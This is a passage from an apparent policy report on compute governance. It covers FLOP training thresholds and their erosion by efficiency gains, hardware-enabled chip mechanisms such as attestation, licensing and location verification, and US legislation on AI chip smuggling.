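Sastry and colleagues expected a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to affect only large companies, because that much compute would cost "no less than $100 million" from a cloud provider. This considerably understated the cost, because their footnote prices a run of GPT-4's estimated size, 2 × 10^25 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $520 million, and one at the European threshold about $52 million.

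### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, thought that thresholds would catch the wrong models. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024), Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small new models often beat large older ones. Hooker cites Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B from the year before. Llama had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Estimating training compute as six times parameters times tokens gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so the better model used about a fifth of the compute.

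Training compute also doesn't capture improvements made after training. A developer can give a finished model tools, or let it reason for longer before it answers, without increasing its training compute. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler had conceded much of this two months earlier, calling compute an imperfect proxy for risk and warning against using it alone to decide which safety measures a developer needs. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since those models only have to go through some extra checks. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, particularly Hooker's small, capable ones, because they never get the closer scrutiny. The EU AI Act partly deals with this by letting the Commission designate a model that falls below 10^25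 FLOP, though the Commission would first have to notice the model.

### Sixfold gains in efficiency

How quickly a threshold goes out of date depends on algorithmic efficiency. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that it rises about sixfold a year. The time it takes for the required compute to fall tenfold is then:

ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years

A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 after about 15 months and 10^24 after about two and a half years. Even with the yearly reviews that Sastry and colleagues recommend, a threshold meant to catch a particular capability would be six times too high by the next review.

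Inspectors of the kind Shavit imagined would have even more trouble keeping up. Each year they would have to find training runs a sixth as large among a stock of chips 2.6 times as large, which would take about 16 times as many inspections. Enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP would take 31 inspectors at the end of 2026. If the limit were lowered each year to keep covering the same capability, it would take nearly 500 inspectors a year later and about 7,500 the year after that.

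These figures may be too pessimistic, because not everyone benefits equally from better algorithms. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that improve efficiency more in larger runs. In its hypothetical example, a design that uses only part of the network for each token improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP but fourfold at 10^25. If much of the sixfold gain comes from such methods, developers with less compute will need longer than 15 months.

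Greater efficiency also helps the developers who already have the most compute. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given capability, from a performance effect, which lets each developer do more with the compute it has. Suppose one developer can use 10^27 FLOP and another 10^25. If efficiency improves sixfold in a year, the smaller developer can then do what used to take 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the larger one what would have taken 6 × 10^27. At that rate, the smaller developer reaches the larger one's starting point after about 31 months, but by then the larger one has also advanced and still has a hundred times as much compute.

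If this is right, regulators can keep using compute to monitor the newest capabilities, which appear first among a few big spenders, but not to keep any particular capability rare for long. Heim had already described compute governance as temporary in the June 2023 interview, which was partly about what would have to follow it. It would stop being useful as dangerous models came within reach of people with ordinary amounts of compute.

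### Frontier models below the threshold

The argument from the performance effect assumes that the newest capabilities come from the biggest training runs. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer cast doubt on that assumption. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Outside estimates had usually been too high. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes training after the initial pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). A reply to the post points out that the company's largest models could still have used more, because Kaplan's claim covers only "most" models.

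The sixfold estimate makes the figure less surprising. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and a year of sixfold progress would cut the compute needed to match it to about 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is still awkward for SB 53, because the law doesn't count a model trained with less than 10^26 operations as a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic would still be covered if it had trained even one model above that threshold, but a company could now in principle reach the frontier of AI capability without ever training one.

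In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft federal bill written by Anthropic that would set a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Sacks thought the bill would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his claim that 10^25 is about 100 times below the leading models. Kaplan's figures suggest that the gap is less than tenfold for many Claude models. Sacks still has a point about start-ups, since a well-funded one could afford $52 million, and chips have become faster since Sastry and colleagues made the assumptions behind that price. There may no longer be a single FLOP threshold that separates the leading developers from the rest. SB 53 partly avoids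 this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

International agreements can't use revenue in the same way, and backslashN calls Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for plans that rely on verifying compute. A hidden data centre with 10,000 H100s would take about nine months to perform 10^26 FLOP, but with Anthropic's methods its owner could train some frontier models in less time. Anthropic keeps many of those methods secret, but such secrets are much easier to steal than a data centre.

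Kaplan was writing about a possible alternative to counting FLOP, proposed by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Companies would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss improves with better algorithms as well as with more compute, so a limit based on it wouldn't go out of date the way a FLOP threshold does. But pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, and an inspector can't work it out from chips and power bills.

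### Cutting off access to chips

A developer may need many chips even if one of its models has a low FLOP count, because it also runs experiments and serves customers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Denying a company chips could therefore slow it down even if thresholds no longer identify the most capable models.

A recent American rule is an early test. Chinese companies had got around export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, one of the loopholes that Sastry and colleagues listed in 2024. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for large amounts of this overseas computing power. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases,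 up from six months, if it loses overseas access entirely. Its competitor Z.AI had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of the year but may now have to wait until early 2027 or later.

These forecasts were made a week after the rule took effect, and Moonshot's is about a complete loss of access. OpenAI and Anthropic are also slowing Chinese developers by getting better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Z.AI's flagship was already late, partly for that reason.

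Z.AI has released a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, a shortage of chips may hold it back less than the hardware figures would lead one to expect. Still, the rule seems to be affecting who rents the chips. The Business Times also reports that Asian data centres have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand.

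## Building rules and location checks into AI chips

Export controls mostly work at the point of sale. After that, a government has to rely on paperwork, intelligence and occasional site visits to learn where a chip went and what its owner does with it. Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) would build some of these checks into the chip or its firmware, as security functions that report how the owner uses the chip or limit what it can do.

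### How a chip proves what it is running

Most HEM designs start with a security module, a small protected part of the chip that stores a secret number called a private key. The module uses this key to sign data. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the module can produce it. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, explain how such signatures could let an outsider trust a chip's reports about itself. The process goes roughly like this:

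1. The manufacturer puts a permanent key into the chip and signs the firmware it approves.
2. Whenever the chip starts, it checks the firmware's signature and loads only approved versions.
3. A verifier somewhere else sends the chip a random number.
4. The security module hashes the loaded firmware, signs the hash together with the random number, and sends the result back.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer.

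The last three steps make up remote attestation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), Nvidia's H100 already has the parts this requires because Nvidia designed the chip for clouds that many customers share.

The value of this to a government depends on what the approved firmware does. It could save the weight snapshots that Shavit wanted, or count operations and sign the total. A signed total would help a developer show that a training run had stayed below a threshold, but the developer could report only some of the chips in the run. O'Gara and colleagues therefore think a verifier would also need to know which chips were connected to each other.

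### Licences and fixed sets

In January 2024, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, introduced the concept of HEMs and discussed two of them. Its subtitle describes the goal as "technical solutions to exempt items" from the export controls on AI chips. If a chip had built-in limits, the United States might be able to sell it in places where it wouldn't sell an ordinary one.

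Offline licensing is meant for chips that end up with the wrong owner. Each chip needs a licence, which is a cryptographic key that a regulator issues and that expires after a set amount of computation. A licence for 10^21 FLOP would last an H100 about 29 days at 40% of its peak speed. In the RAND design, as Ansari describes it, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance, so a smuggled cluster of 10,000 H100s would perform like 100. Intel already sells extra processor features in a similar way. Short licences would leave a smuggler with less usable computation, but they would make honest customers depend on frequent renewals.

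Fixed sets are meant to stop a buyer from combining legally obtained chips into a supercomputer. The manufacturer assigns each chip to a small group, or pod. Chips exchange data at full speed within the pod and very slowly outside it. The US Commerce Department had asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte per second between pods, one six-hundredth of the data rate in its 2022 chip rule. A pod could still run models or train small ones, but it would be far too small for frontier training. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible version, in which each chip checks the identity of the others and connects to only a certain number of them, which a regulator could later raise or lower.

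Chips in large clusters often fail, and replacing one is awkward if its group is fixed. A bigger problem is that developers are learning to train models with less communication between chips. Ansari cites start-ups that trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. The computers training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Frontier models are far larger, and nobody knows whether the methods will work as well for them. If they do, O’Gara and colleagues expect them to undermine limits on cluster size much more than they undermine licences or location checks.

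### Security against the chip's owner

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) appeared in the same month as the RAND paper and proposed a more general platform. A hardened security module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware and, where required, its licence were up to date. Governments could then change the rules through software updates. Much of the technology is already in use. Apple uses it to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

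These products mostly protect an owner against somebody else. An export control has to work against the owner, who has the chip on a bench and can take it apart. CNAS distinguishes three settings:

- In a minimally adversarial setting, few owners have much reason to attack the mechanism.
- In a covertly adversarial one, owners may cheat if they expect to get away with it, as Shavit assumes of his prover.
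- In an openly adversarial one, they don't care who finds out.

If inspectors can visit occasionally, it may be enough for tampering to leave permanent marks; otherwise, the chip has to withstand the attack. CNAS suggests starting with firmware updates for chips going to countries with a high risk of smuggling, then making tampering visible, and only later trying to make chips tamper-proof.

CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate security. Ansari cites a further four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. That second period may now be too long an estimate, because at the current rate of growth new chips would make up most of the world's AI compute within two years. But neither period starts until the companies commit to the work, which would mean giving up some control over their products. CNAS therefore recommends offering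 them better access to export markets in return.

Heim, who had co-written the RAND paper, warned in 2024 against promoting HEMs prematurely. Technical work since then supports the warning. A 2025 paper by O'Gara and colleagues, based on an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, still lists protection against well-resourced attackers as an open problem.

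### A supervisor for every chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are the most ambitious design. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned a three-part study of them, which begins with Petrie, Aarne and colleagues' *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller processor that monitors the chip's instructions and all data going in and out. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could permanently disable itself.

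The supervising processor could enforce many kinds of rules, including ones devised after the chip was made. It could count FLOP, record hashes of the training data, or show that a chip had not done prohibited work. Its design would be public so that rival governments could inspect it, and changing a rule could require the consent of most or all of them. This would address the objection that whoever issues licences could switch off another country's computers, a power the IAEA does not have over nuclear plants.

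Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues are confident some version of FlexHEG is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the supervision would slow the chip down. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still describes FlexHEG as conceptual and recommends working on offline licensing and fixed sets in parallel.

Ansari rated FlexHEG and 19 other mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table shows some of the ratings.

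| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; physical inspection; export controls |
| Near-term | Location checks in software; a chip registry |
| Needs research and development | Counting FLOP on the chip; proof of training; FlexHEG; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | Network limits built into chips; training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties |

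Offline licensing still needs research, and the fixed set is speculative. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, though physical inspection is a partial exception because it is possible today. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious one.

Ansari thinks that making tampering visible would be enough even against a state, whose laboratories could break into individual chips but not into thousands at a reasonable cost. A weakness that someone introduces during design or manufacturing is a more serious danger, because every chip would have it. Time may also be short, because HEMs depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and China is trying hard to make its own.

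### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Location checks ask much less of the hardware. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends a random number to a chip, which signs it and returns it. The server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per ms ÷ 2

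A reply after 10 ms puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delays. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without a faster connection. A radio link can be about 50% faster than fibre, so a cautious verifier might allow 1,500 km. With several servers, the chip must be in the area where the circles around them all overlap.

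How well location checks work depends on geography. Singapore is almost 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan and farther from the mainland, so a server there could confirm that any chip replying within 10 ms was in neither place. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so even a reply to a server there within 2 ms wouldn't prove that the chip was on the Vietnamese side.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, found this method less exact than GPS but harder to fool, and precise enough for export controls. They estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says that manufacturers could add the function through a firmware update. This would be a big advantage over designs that need new hardware, which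 can't be added to chips already in use.

### CSET's comparison of location checks

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined. If each were about as fast as an H100, they could fill 45 of the 10,000-chip data centres that Koopmanschap and Barten consider hard to find. Court cases and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, but these give only a minimum for the total. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace some of the likely routes, which include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

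Tavenner was interviewing Jacob Feldgoise about *Tracking AI Chips*, a study that Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in October 2026. All of them work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The study compares five kinds of location check:

- physical inspections;
- inspections in which the owner mails in the chip;
- inspections by video;
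- inventory management software;
- geolocation, which includes GPS, clues from the surrounding network, and ping-based checks.

A good method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others weren't secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each of the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more chips per dollar than ping-based checks. This result is unlikely to depend on one particular guess about smuggling or costs, although all the scenarios share the same underlying model. CSET recommends a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections, which would be especially useful for following up suspicious results.

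Feldgoise stresses that ping-based checks have serious limitations. They give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but nobody knows how much smuggling they would deter. The Commerce Department would still need people to pursue the leads. A chip that is offline can't respond to a ping, so the check can't locate it. Some export-controlled chips also lack the protected area that would hold the signing key.

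*The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, objects that the system would be a target. CSET's design needs between 39 and 500 servers, which attackers could overload, or mislead by manipulating network delays. R Street also argues that adding a network path into the chip's protected area would defeat the purpose of protecting that area. This seems overstated, since the H100 can already produce signed reports for outsiders, but the firmware would need careful testing.

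Another objection is that knowing a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company or train models for an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks would not have caught the Chinese developers who rented chips abroad before the November 2026 rule, because those chips were in permitted locations.

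### The Chip Security Act

Location checks are the first hardware-enabled mechanism to come close to being required by American law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced their version on 15 May, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The act would require exported AI chips to have some way of verifying their location. The Senate bill avoided anything like offline licensing and, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

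The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Under the main provisions, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" for chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. This wording would apparently exempt a chip already in a foreign data centre until someone moved it or passed it on.

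The department could choose ping-based checks, on-site audits or something else. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the bill calls the audits "periodic" but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced. An owner who knew the date could bring the missing chips back for the day.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also wanted proof that the technology worked worldwide before the law required it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replied that this demand was circular, because nobody could prove the technology worked worldwide without deploying it. It added that prototypes already run on H100s.

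Nvidia may have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that the company's representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) both relay the interview. Foster said the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

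Nvidia's products are better evidence than Foster's recollection. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country they are in. *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 the company said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify where their chips were. Nvidia clearly considers some form of tracking practical, though it hasn't said whether the software could stop a determined smuggler.

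The bill's supporters now want to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include it along with two other export-control bills. His was the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the other two bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The other covers chipmaking equipment.

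None of this was law by 4 December, and the final text of the defence bill had not yet appeared. Nvidia had successfully lobbied to remove a similar export measure from the previous year's bill. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the final text allows that choice, the Commerce Department could require only inventory software, which CSET judged not secure enough.
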